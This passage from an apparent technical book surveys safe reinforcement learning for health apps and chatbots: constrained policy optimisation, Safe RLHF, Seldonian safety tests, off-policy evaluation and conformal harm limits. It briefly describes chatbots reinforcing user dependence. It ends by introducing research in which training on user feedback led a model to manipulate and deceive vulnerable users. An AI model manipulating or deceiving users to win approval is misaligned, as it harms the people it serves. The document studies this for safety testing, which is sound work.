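maximise E[A_r(s, a)]
subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d,
and average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ.

A_r and A_c are *advantages*, which measure how much more reward and cost an action brings than the current policy usually would from that state. The last line defines a *trust region*, within which estimates made from the current policy's data should still be roughly right.

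If the trust region let the invented app change q by at most 0.1 per update, a program starting from no prompts on distressed days would go through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and stop at 0.5, where the cost reaches 3. It would never exceed the limit, because in this example the predicted cost is exact. In general it isn't, since a new policy leads people into different states. The 2017 paper bounds the error. If the update is solved exactly from a policy within the limit, the new cost is at most

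d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.95, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 5.4 units, which would be nearly useless against a limit of 3. Real excesses are often smaller, but the guarantee does not promise it.

The method also simplifies the constraint and the trust region to make each step computable. Hazra and colleagues say that these approximations hurt performance and that the method takes a lot of computation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares it with adding a multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. This alternative takes few code changes but can oscillate.

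### Learning from stored medical records

When a policy is learned from stored records, a treatment may look excellent only because the records contain almost no cases like it. Penalizing harm doesn't solve this problem. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common remedy, lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the data. But a series of actions that are each common in the records can still take a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover.

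*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, from May 2025, constrains both. It uses data from 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a public database, with each stay divided into 4-hour steps over up to 72 hours. The state has 13 features, such as oxygen levels, urine output and age. The actions are the volume of intravenous fluid and the highest dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score of organ failure, so it rises as the organs recover.

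Two constraints encode medical knowledge: oxygen saturation should be at least 92%, and urine output should be at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. The method caps the expected total cost of falling below these thresholds, so a patient can still spend some time below either one.

The third constraint uses a classifier, which the paper calls a guardian, to estimate how densely the records cover each combination of patient state and treatment. The researchers set a density threshold so that a chosen small share of the recorded combinations falls below it. The policy incurs a cost whenever it reaches a combination below the threshold, and training caps the expected total of that cost too. The policy can therefore depart from what clinicians did, but only where the records cover the combination reasonably well.

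Training takes place in a simulator. Given a patient's state and treatment, the simulator finds the most similar cases in the records and predicts the patient's next state from what happened in those cases. Constrained Policy Optimization then searches for the best policy in the simulator. The researchers compared the resulting policy with seven alternatives, each trained with five random seeds. "Agreement" is the share of decisions in which the policy's doses were close to the clinicians'.

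| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Simulated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded care | – | 6.3% |
| CQL | 79% | 4.9% |
| CQL with guardian | 91% | 5.5% |
| A variant of CQL | 83% | 4.8% |
| The variant with guardian | 83% | 5.2% |
| Simulator training, no constraints | Almost none | Not available |
| Simulator training with guardian | 57% | 2.3% |
| Simulator training with oxygen and urine constraints | Almost none | Not available |
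| Full method: all three constraints | 55% | 1.4% |

Under the full method, simulated mortality was 78% lower than under recorded care, and reward was 51% higher. States with too little oxygen were 49.8% less common, and states with too little urine output were 19.6% less common.

The guardian seems to matter most. Without it, the policies trained in the simulator recommended doses unlike anything clinicians gave, and their simulated patients drifted so far from the data that the researchers could not estimate mortality. With the guardian alone, low urine output fell by 19.0%, so the explicit urine constraint added almost nothing to that result. But the guardian slightly raised simulated mortality for both versions of CQL, although the paper describes its benefits as general.

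The 1.4% mortality is a prediction about simulated patients. The same kind of similar-case model was used to train the policy and to estimate its death rate, so if the model overestimates the benefit of a treatment, training will favour that treatment and the evaluation will repeat the error. The records also omit some of what clinicians saw at the bedside. If clinicians gave high vasopressor doses to patients who looked worse in ways nobody recorded, the model will wrongly attribute some of the deaths to the drug, and a policy that gives less of it will look better than it is. Staying close to recorded practice reduces errors from sparse data, but it does not reduce this error, which can persist however many records there are.

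The paper also proves that a policy meeting the guardian constraint stays within the recorded territory with high probability, and that with enough data it is safe and close to optimal. The formula for the first result is hard to take as practical guidance, because with 95% confidence and a gap of 0.01 between the two tolerances, it requires only 13 recorded examples to map a territory with 15 dimensions. The experiments also used a simpler density estimate in place of the classifier in the theorem. The researchers note that the data come from a single hospital system, that the model leaves out antibiotics and ventilator settings, and that clinicians may find it hard to see why the guardian's boundary lies where it does. They present the method as decision support, and only a prospective study could show whether it helps patients.

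### Safe RLHF for language models

Chatbot developers usually train on people's ratings, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A single rating mixes helpfulness and harm. A rater may prefer a detailed reply about fasting to a cautious one, even if the detail would endanger someone with an eating disorder. *Safe RLHF*, by Dai and colleagues (2024), asks raters about the two separately. One model learns from the helpfulness labels and predicts a reward r(x, y) for a reply y to a prompt x. Another learns from the harm labels and predicts a cost c(x, y). Training then maximises average reward subject to

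E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

using PPO, a Lagrange multiplier and a KL charge that keeps the model close to its starting point. A later variant, high-confidence RLHF, adds a statistical test to guard against error in the estimated average.

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a model's replies, usually to 0, with negative costs for safe replies and positive costs for harmful ones. Nine very safe replies at −1 can therefore offset one seriously harmful reply at +9. A chatbot that answers thousands of harmless questions about sleep can meet the limit even if it gives a few terrible answers about suicide. Setting a minimum cost of zero prevents this kind of offsetting.

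The learned cost can also be wrong. Raters compare pairs of replies, and Pandit and colleagues show by calculation that a reply labelled safe can end up with a positive cost because other safe replies in the data are safer. Five replies are enough for this to happen, since they give ten comparisons but only five labels. In a test on 1,000 prompts, Pandit and colleagues' own cost model marked 898 of their chatbot's replies as safe, and experts agreed on 842. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 230 of the same replies as safe. It seemed to respond to wording rather than meaning. For example, when a prompt asked how a character in a book could pick a lock, it scored advice to call a locksmith as harmful. A cost model like that might penalise a chatbot for asking directly about suicide, which a person at risk often needs.

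People who compared replies to 1,172 prompts found Pandit and colleagues' chatbot less harmful than the Safe RLHF one 677 times and more harmful 455 times, with 40 ties. They found it more helpful 602 times and less helpful 503 times. The new chatbot had both a different cost model and the fixed penalty, so the comparison cannot show how much either contributed. On 120 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, 106 of its replies counted as safe, against 22 for Safe RLHF. This is the most striking result, but it is even weaker evidence because the scores came from the cost model used to train the new chatbot.

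Retraining a language model each time someone changes the limit is expensive. Chittepu and colleagues instead apply the multiplier when the model answers. They sample replies to a small set of prompts and use bisection to find the λ at which the average cost meets the limit. The system then generates several replies to each user and sends the one with the highest r − λc. A clinician could tighten the limit in an afternoon. The calibration depends on the sample prompts resembling what users write, and distressed users may well write differently.

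All these methods score replies one at a time, but some of the harms in question come from a pattern across many replies. Suppose a lonely user talks to a chatbot every night for three months, and every night it replies, warmly and truthfully, that it is glad to hear from them. Raters would give each reply a cost of zero, so the penalty would be zero however large the multiplier. The reward model may also score these replies highly for their warmth, in which case training would encourage the pattern that the constraint was supposed to limit.

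Including slow harm would require a state that carries the history of earlier conversations and a cost based on something measured later, such as the dependence score at 90 days. Learning from such a cost is very hard. At ten replies a day, one score reflects 900 replies and everything else in the person's life, so it is almost impossible to tell from the data which replies mattered. It is more realistic to limit things the system can count, such as weekly hours of contact or how often it encourages the user to stay, and to compare whole versions of the chatbot on the later score. The counts are proxies, so the comparison still has to show that limiting them reduces dependence.

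### Protecting people while the program learns

A method that ends with a safe policy may try harmful ones during training. If each round of the worked run were a month with real users, they would spend seven months at twice the limit before the penalty first rose high enough to stop the prompts. Starting the penalty at 3 would give four months without prompts on distressed days, but in the fifth month the penalty would be 1.8 and the app would prompt on every distressed day. These harmful policies hurt nobody when the program learns in a simulator or from records, but an app that learns during use has to limit them.

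*Safe exploration* means that every policy the program tries on people must meet the constraints. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published a version for RLHF in November 2026, which they call SafeX-RLHF. It covers the slightly altered policies that the program tries out to learn which changes people prefer, as well as the main policy. Their method adds a *log barrier* to the objective, a term that falls without limit as the policy approaches the boundary. With one constraint, the program maximises

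J_r(π) + η log(d − J_c(π)).

In the small example, this gives a safety margin of η/2 units. With η = 1, the policy stops at a cost of 2.5 and earns 29 points. With η = 0.2, it stops at 2.9 and earns 29.8.

The true margins are unknown, so the program estimates them from people's judgements of whether replies are acceptable and uses the pessimistic end of each estimate. It then keeps each step small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the program tries stays within the limits. The proof assumes a starting policy that is known to be safe by some margin, judgements that relate to actual harm through a known formula, and a policy whose behaviour changes smoothly. It also assumes that whenever constraints are close to being violated, some change to the policy improves all of them at once. The guarantee applies to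 average costs, so the costs for an individual user may still exceed the limits.

In a simulated problem with six states, an ordinary primal-dual method broke the constraints in about two-thirds of its rounds, while the new method never did. When the two methods were used to train a small language model, the ordinary one broke the limit in 43.5% of rounds and the new one in none. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the new method and to 2.94 with the ordinary one. The ordinary method still averaged 2.86 in the rounds where it stayed within the limit, so staying within the limit throughout training did reduce helpfulness.

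The main obstacle is the amount of feedback required. The program adjusted only eight parameters of the language model, and its judgements came from simulated raters. Each round used 256 judgements for each of 1,024 replies, plus 256 judgements of helpfulness and 256 of harm for each of 512 pairs. Over 300 rounds, that is about 157 million judgements, more than any health app could collect from people. Each judgement also concerned a single reply, so the guarantee would not cover harms that develop slowly.

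Apps that choose among a few prompts have an easier option, which is to enforce the constraint with an action filter outside the learned policy. For example, a filter can cap prompts at three on distressed days without an estimate of what the policy will do on average. The cap holds from the first day, even if the policy is still choosing badly, as long as the app recognises distressed days.

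## Testing constraints on held-out data before release

Training tends to make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a developer compares 50 versions of the small invented app, each with a true cost of 3 units, and estimates each cost from the training data with an independent error of about 0.1. The lowest of the 50 estimates will typically be about 2.78. If the developer picks that version, its apparent margin of 0.22 units is due to chance, and its average cost among new users will still be 3 units. A safety test therefore uses *held-out* data, which the developer sets aside before training begins.

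### The Seldonian scheme

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), built a general scheme around such a test. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. A typical one works in four steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to train a candidate policy, aiming for a high reward and a good chance of passing the test.
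3. It uses the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost.
4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Let π̂ be the policy that comes out and δ the largest acceptable probability of failure. With a limit d on the average cost J_c, the guarantee is

Pr(J_c(π̂) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

where "no solution found" counts as staying within the limit. The probability refers to the data. If many developers ran the whole procedure, each with a fresh sample of users, at most a share δ of them would release a policy that breaks the limit. With δ = 0.05, this does not mean that 95% of users are safe. Asking for certainty would be useless, as UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page about the scheme, explains, because the algorithm could then never act at all.

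When the algorithm returns "No solution found", the existing policy usually stays in place, which is safe only if that policy was already safe. The scheme also does not protect anyone from a harm that nobody thought to specify, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge.

### One test, worked through

With n held-out users, an average cost m and a standard deviation s, Student's t-test gives the upper bound

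U = m + t × s / √n.

For 95% confidence, t is about 1.65 or 1.66 at the sample sizes used here. Suppose the candidate's average cost is 2.90 units, 0.10 below the limit of 3, and the standard deviation is 1.

| Held-out users | Average cost | t × s / √n | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.90 | 0.166 | 3.066, which is 0.066 above the limit | No solution found |
| 400 | 2.90 | 0.082 | 2.982, which is 0.018 below the limit | Release |

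The same observed average passes with 400 users and fails with 100, so a failed test does not show that a policy is unsafe. Because the observed average also varies between samples, a policy whose true cost is 2.90 would pass about 25% of the time with 100 users and 64% with 400. The developer would need about 620 users for an 80% chance of passing.

A policy that passes the test may also still break the limit. Suppose 100 teams each test a candidate on 400 users. The true cost is just above the limit of 3 for 90 of the candidates and 2.90 for the other ten. About 4.5 of the 90 will pass, along with 6.4 of the ten, so roughly two in five of the released policies break the limit. The test's guarantee still holds, since fewer than 5% of the teams released a bad policy. But if most candidates were bad, we can infer little from that guarantee about whether a released policy meets the limit.

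The 400 samples also have to be independent, which in a health app normally means 400 different users, because days from the same person resemble each other. If the correlation between any two days of one user is 0.3, then 420 days from 14 users carry about as much information as 43 independent days.

The t-test also assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this approximation, requiring only that every cost lie in a known range, but it needs much more data. If a user's monthly cost could be anything from 0 to 30 units and the observed average were 2.90, showing that the true average is within the limit would take about 135,000 users.

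Finally, the developer can use the held-out data only once. If a candidate fails and the developer adjusts it and retests it on the same users, those users have become training data. Even with fresh users each time, if the developer tests ten policies that are just above the limit, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

Splitting the data also leaves less for training. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole dataset for both training and testing. It adds random noise when shortlisting policies, so that no single record affects the choice much, and then widens the confidence bounds to allow for the remaining influence. It looks for a policy that improves a main outcome while keeping several "guardrail" outcomes close to their level under the existing policy. On data about text messages from a technology company, it raised the rate of finding acceptable policies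 by up to 300% compared with other methods offering the same guarantees. The method covers single decisions and a finite list of candidate policies. The message data involved commercial outcomes, so the test showed a gain in statistical efficiency but did not measure effects on health.

### The insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested their scheme on a bolus calculator, which works out how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously, and too little leaves it high. They used a detailed simulator of human metabolism in place of a real patient, and each record covered one day.

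The constraint required that a new policy not make low blood sugar more common than under the initial policy, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels. The person setting the constraint does not need to know which calculator settings cause low blood sugar. According to UMass Amherst, a medical researcher could look at past blood sugar traces and mark those that fell too low.

A very similar algorithm with no safety test served as the comparison. Its reward penalised low blood sugar, yet across 200 trials it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, because it kept the initial policy until it had enough evidence to change it. It could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

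Because the two algorithms were otherwise so alike, the experiment is good evidence that a penalty alone does not prevent harm when data are scarce. It is weaker evidence about patients, because every day in the simulator followed the same equations, whereas a person may fall ill or change jobs. The limit was also relative, so a patient whose initial settings caused frequent low blood sugar could keep having it just as often. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

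### High-confidence RLHF

Safe RLHF trains a chatbot to keep the average cost of its replies within a limit, but nothing in it tests the finished model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian test and make training more cautious. During training, the model has to satisfy

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

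where τ is the limit and K depends on the required confidence and the number of samples. The researchers enlarge K further, because training compares many versions of the model on the same data. The finished model then answers 4,000 held-out prompts, a learned cost model scores the replies, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average at 90% confidence.

The new method was used to train three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. A larger language model then compared the Llama version's replies with those of a Safe RLHF version on 100 new prompts. It judged the new method's reply more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It judged the reply less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29. These automated judgments suggest that the extra caution did not make the Llama model less helpful.

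To estimate how often the method fails, Chittepu and colleagues ran it 30 times with the smallest model, each time on a resampled training set of size 1,000, with τ = 0. None of the 30 models broke the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of no failures in 30 independent trials would be (1 − p)³⁰, which drops to 5% at p = 9.5%. The result is compatible with any failure rate up to about 9.5%, just under the 10% that the method allows. The training sets were also resampled from one dataset, so the trials were less independent than they would have been with 30 newly collected datasets. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment gave no example of the test stopping an unsafe model.

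A separate experiment varied the limit, using the Llama model with 72,000 training samples. Lower values of τ are stricter.

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Broken | Broken |
| High-confidence RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Each entry comes from a single run, as the researchers point out, so the table cannot establish a failure rate. The difference at the two strictest limits probably comes from the cautious training, because a test can only reject a model, not make it safer.

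The safety test as printed contains an error. The paper defines the quantity to be tested as the average cost minus τ, but the printed algorithm computes the bound from the raw costs, without subtracting τ, and checks whether it is at most 0. This makes no difference at τ = 0, so the 30 trials are unaffected. At τ = −12, however, a model with an average cost of −5 could pass the printed test despite exceeding its limit by 7 points. The proof also omits τ, so it covers only τ = 0 among the limits in the table. Comparing the bound with τ instead of 0 fixes the test, and anyone who relies on the method should check that the code does this.

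A more basic difficulty is that nothing in the training ties a score of 0 to the boundary between safe and harmful replies. The cost model learns only from people's judgements of which of two replies is more harmful, and adding 5 to every score would leave these comparisons unchanged. Safe RLHF includes extra terms that push harmful replies above 0 and harmless ones below it, but high-confidence RLHF leaves them out. A model can therefore pass with 90% confidence even when the scores do not separate acceptable replies from harmful ones. A developer could reduce this problem by having clinicians rate a sample of replies and choosing τ from their ratings.

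The guarantee also assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts after release. Suppose 1% of held-out prompts come from users in crisis, and the model's replies have an average cost of 5 on those prompts and −0.2 on the rest. The overall average is about −0.15, within a limit of 0. If the share of crisis prompts rises to 5%, the average becomes 0.06 and the model exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues state this assumption and leave shifts in the prompt mix to future work.

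### Estimating a new policy from old records

A health app's records show only how users reacted to the prompts they received, so its developer cannot replay last month with different prompts, as a chatbot developer could by having a new model answer old user messages. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate from such records what would have happened under a different policy.

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been likely to produce. If b is the policy that generated the records and π is the new one, each user's record gets the weight

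w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a₃₀ | s₃₀) / b(a₃₀ | s₃₀)],

and the estimated cost is the average of w times the recorded cost. If the old policy could have taken every action the new one might take, and the probabilities are correct, this estimate is right on average.

Multiplying 30 ratios can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the invented app had tossed a fair coin each day to decide whether to prompt. A new deterministic policy would match a user's whole 30-day record with probability (1/2)³⁰, or about one in a billion. With 10,000 users, there would almost certainly be no matching record, and the estimated cost would be 0 whatever the policy did. Policies that prompt with a probability closer to 1/2 are easier to evaluate.

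| Daily chance of a prompt under the new policy | Records worth about as much as one user observed under that policy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 70% | 86 |
| 80% | 10,000 |
| 90% | 2.8 million |
| 100% | 1.1 billion |

The *effective sample size* is the number of records divided by the figure in the second column. A thousand users give an effective sample size of about 300 for a policy that prompts 60% of the time, and about 12 for one that prompts 70% of the time.

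Shorter histories help a great deal. If each day's cost depended only on that day's state and prompt, and earlier prompts did not affect later states, the app would need only one ratio per day, which is never more than 2. The invented example makes these assumptions, but with real users they would leave out the harms that the constraint is meant to catch.

An *outcome model* uses the records to predict the cost of each action in each state, and the developer uses these predictions, instead of weights, to estimate the new policy's cost. A common version, fitted Q evaluation, starts with a rough estimate of the long-term value of every action and improves it repeatedly by working backwards from recorded next states. The results vary less than those of importance sampling. But if the model is wrong about situations that the records barely cover, the estimate will be wrong too, and the calculation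 will not reveal the error.

*Doubly robust* estimates combine the two methods by starting from the model's prediction and using weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the formula in Cho and colleagues estimates the cost of action k for a person with characteristics X as

μ(k, X) + 1[A = k] × (Y − μ(k, X)) / e(k, X).

Here μ is the predicted cost, A is the recorded action, Y is the recorded cost, and e is the probability that the old policy chose action k. Suppose the model predicts a cost of 0.6 for a prompt, the true average cost is 0.7, and the app prompted half the time.

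| What the record contains | Share of records | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, cost 1 | 35% | 2 | 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.5 = 1.4 |
| Prompt, cost 0 | 15% | 0 | 0.6 − 0.6 / 0.5 = −0.6 |
| No prompt | 50% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both methods recover the true average of 0.7 even though the model was wrong, but the doubly robust values have less than half the variance (0.43 against 0.91). If the developer has to estimate the probabilities e as well, the doubly robust estimate is still right in large samples if either the estimated probabilities or the predictions are correct.

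None of these methods removes *hidden confounding*, which may also affect the sepsis records discussed earlier, where clinicians may have acted on signs that nobody recorded. In a hypothetical service, human coaches decide when to send prompts. Among days that look identical in the records, half are good for the user and half are bad, and the coaches can tell which from unlogged phone calls. They prompt on 80% of the good days, when a prompt does harm 10% of the time, and on 20% of the bad days, when it does harm 50% of the time. The records will show harm after 18% of prompts, and all three methods would settle on that figure for a policy that prompts every day, although its true rate of harm would be 30%.

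Agreement between methods is a useful check but not proof, because, as Zhao notes, the methods share the same assumptions. He asks for results from at least two kinds of estimator where feasible, with confidence intervals, the effective sample size and the share of decisions that the records do not reliably cover. The test data should also come from a later period or another site, because a random split hides differences between institutions and changes in practice. The best protection against confounding is to randomise the old policy's choices and store the probability of every action. Apps such as HeartSteps can do this at little risk.

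### Ruling out rare harms

A test of average cost can miss a severe but rare harm. If a policy seriously harms one user in 1,000, a sample of 400 users will contain no such case about 67% of the time. The average and standard deviation will then look reassuring.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule to surgeons. If none of n patients has had a complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. To show that a harm affects fewer than 1 user in 1,000, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 independent users without an event. The exact calculation, which solves 0.999ⁿ = 0.05, gives 2,995.

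Several things push the number up:

- If one event occurs, the developer needs about 4,700 users to support the same claim.
- If the app detects only 70% of events, 3,000 users with no *detected* event show only that the rate is below about 1 in 700. It would take almost 4,300 users to get back to 1 in 1,000.
- If the claim has to hold separately for speakers of five languages, each language needs its own 3,000 users.

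A safe policy may also fail the test by chance. If its true event rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of seeing no events among 3,000 users is only 22%.

The rule works best for events that the app itself causes, such as failing to show a crisis contact. Suicidal crises and emergency admissions also happen to people who don't use the app, so the developer needs a comparison group. A trial needs roughly 18,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a policy doubles a rate of 1 in 1,000, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Few health apps will manage a trial that large before release. For the rarest and worst harms, a hard exclusion is usually more realistic than statistical proof that a learned policy will avoid them.

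A chatbot developer could easily collect 3,000 replies to simulated crisis messages, but the results would support a claim only about that collection of messages. If the messages are rewordings of 30 original scripts, the 3,000 replies may provide little more information than 30 independent trials.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods turn any predictive score into a statement with a known error rate by comparing a new case with held-out ones. Suppose 99 held-out people and one new person come from the same population, and a model gives each a score without ties. The new person is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance of being among the top five is exactly 5%. A poor model makes the method less useful but does not change this error rate.

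Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, apply this idea to individual harm. They begin with a treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A policy that maximises the average outcome would treat everybody. Their method, published in September 2026, instead requires

P(the person gets the treatment and does worse than without it) ≤ α.

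If α = 0.05 and the policy makes decisions for 1,000 new people, it harms at most 50 of them on average.

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, so even past cases of harm are uncertain. When the outcome is either good or bad, a treated person who did badly may be a case of harm, and so may an untreated person who would have done badly on treatment. The method uses observable stand-ins for harm and selects held-out people from the trial arm with the more precise stand-in. It then computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the treatment would harm a new person, who gets the treatment only if the p-value is at most α.

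For randomised experiments, the guarantee holds at any sample size and with any outcome model. With observational records, it holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if there is no hidden confounding and the model of either treatment choice or outcomes is correct. Jin and Egami report that the method controlled harm reliably in simulations. They also used it to choose whom to treat in a study of an AI intervention meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, where it kept the harm rate tightly controlled.

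The limit counts harm as a share of everyone, including people who get no treatment. If the policy treats only 10% of people and α is 0.05, up to half of those treated could be harmed without exceeding the limit. Treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy the limit, so the guarantee alone does not show that a policy chooses well. The method also covers only one decision per person. An app that decided daily with α = 0.05 could cause an average of 1.5 harmful outcomes per user in 30 days. If its earlier decisions changed the user's later condition, the held-out people would also no longer be a fair comparison.

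Two studies from September 2025 use conformal thresholds in sequential care. Both come from Waymark, a company that coordinates care for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients, such as whom to contact and whether to phone or visit. They used a simple model to predict the risk of an unplanned emergency visit or admission soon after each decision. They then set a threshold at the 90th percentile of predicted risk, removed the decisions above it, and trained a policy on the rest.

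Harm followed 1.82% of all recorded steps and 1.15% of the 87.9% that remained after high-risk steps were removed. The paper presents the difference as a 36.8% reduction, but this figure does not measure any effect of the policy. Removing high-risk steps lowers the harm rate in the remaining data, just as a hospital's death rate would fall if it stopped counting its sickest patients. Based on the published figures, harm followed about 6.7% of the removed steps, and removing them from the data did not prevent those emergencies.

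The threshold also guarantees less than its name suggests. It keeps about 90% of steps whatever the level of harm, so if every patient's predicted risk doubled, the threshold would double too and the same steps would remain. The model predicts risk from the patient's situation, without using the action. It can identify patients at risk, who may be the ones who most need contact, but it cannot show whether a phone call or a visit would be safer for them.

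The other study, *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), sets a separate threshold for each group. One version aims to keep an equal share of steps in every group, and it succeeded, keeping between 87.5% and 88.1% for each racial group. Another version caps the harm rate among the steps it keeps. The target was a little over 1%, but the researchers allowed a tolerance of 2 percentage points, so the cap was about 3%, well above the 1.82% rate in the data as a whole. The cap therefore had almost no effect, and the method kept more than 99% of steps.

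Doubly robust estimates barely distinguished the policies, with a 95% interval of −0.171 to −0.144 for the new method and −0.172 to −0.143 for an alternative that imitates past decisions with extra weight on some groups. Estimates from a neural network ranged much more widely, from −4.3 to 4.2. Six of the nine were positive, although no policy could have a positive value because every reward in the data was zero or negative. Basu and colleagues treat these estimates as a secondary check and describe them as unstable. The example suggests that any auditor could start with a quick check of whether the estimates fall between the lowest and highest possible values.

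### Collecting a few more trials where the records are thin

If the records do not cover what a new policy does, more records of the same kind will not help. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, published in October 2026, propose adding a small number of new trials, or *probes*, aimed at the gaps. Their measure of how badly the data fit the policy is

Ψ = Σ (share of time the new policy spends in each situation)² / (share of the data from that situation),

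where a situation is a state together with an action. Ψ equals 1 if the two sets of shares match, and grows without limit as the data for a situation that matters run out.

Suppose a new policy divides its time equally between two situations, but 99% of the records come from the first. Then Ψ is about 25. If probes make up a tenth of the combined data and follow the new policy, Ψ falls to 4.5. If all the probes go to the second situation, it falls to 2.6. In practice, probes can't always start in the situation of interest, so the method accounts for how to reach it. The method also works in rounds, using the results of each to plan the next.

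The largest gains came in a simple grid in which a program has to walk around a wall to reach a goal. The new policy's true value was 3.016. With 100 old records alone, the mean squared error of the estimate was 8.8, which corresponds to a typical error about as large as the value itself. Five probes changed this as follows:

| Data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 100 records | 8.8 |
| 100 records and 5 random probes | 8.5 |
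| 100 records and 5 runs of the new policy | 0.74 |
| 100 records and 5 designed probes | 0.085 |

The advantage of designed probes shrinks as the number of probes grows. With 200 probes, running the new policy gave an error of 0.006, compared with 0.004 for designed probes. The grid also shows that importance sampling can be erratic. One version had an error of 9.7 with 100 records and 1,661 with 200, which can happen when a few records have very large weights.

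In a simulated moon landing with 1,000 old records, 200 designed probes reduced the error from 121 to 24, compared with 55 for runs of the new policy. In a driving simulator based on recorded traffic, designed probes had the lowest error in six of seven settings, and running the new policy was better in the seventh.

Li and colleagues did not test the method in health care, where probing would mean experimenting on patients. Clinicians may have avoided a treatment because they thought it dangerous, and the method would probe that gap in the records if the new policy used the treatment. The method limits the number of probes but not the harm they might do. A developer would have to forbid some actions before planning any probes, and could begin with a simulator or with low-risk choices such as the timing of a message. The method also estimates an average, so it would not find the few users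 whom a policy harms most. The researchers list estimating the worst outcomes as future work.

### How far up the evidence ladder these tests reach

Zhao orders the evidence for a healthcare policy into six levels. Each level depends on the ones below it and does not replace them.

| Rung | Question | What testing before release can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem make clinical sense? | Nothing, because a test takes the cost and the limit as given |
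| Identification | Can the data support the comparison? | Stored action probabilities, coverage checks, a search for confounders |
| Estimation | How does the policy perform on average? | Safety tests, off-policy evaluation, conformal methods, probes in a simulator |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Repeating the estimate for subgroups, other mixes of prompts and stronger confounding |
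| Prospective study | Does the system help people in practice? | Silent trials, cautious probes, randomised trials |
| Lifecycle | Does it keep working? | A baseline for the repeated tests that follow release |

The insulin experiment, high-confidence RLHF and the Medicaid studies all provide evidence about estimation. The Medicaid data come from real patients, but the comparison between policies is weak on identification because staff chose the actions for reasons the records may not contain. The simulated insulin patients have no hidden confounders, but they may differ from real patients. A high-confidence bound does not make up for either weakness, since it allows only for chance variation in the sample.

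A developer can begin moving from estimation to a prospective study with a silent trial, in which the policy runs on live data but nobody receives its prompts. In the invented app, a month-long silent trial would show how many prompts the policy would send on flagged days, and whether current users are distressed as often as those in the held-out data. Measuring how people respond to the prompts would still require a small randomised trial with rules for stopping early. Zhao wants every study to name the most advanced stage of testing it has reached, so that readers do not mistake a simulator result for clinical validation.

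## Testing chatbots for emotional harm

A chatbot can treat almost everyone well and still harm the few people who are easiest to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this failure in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model is now old, but the experiment still shows what a test for emotional harm needs to detect.

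### Harm aimed at two users in a hundred

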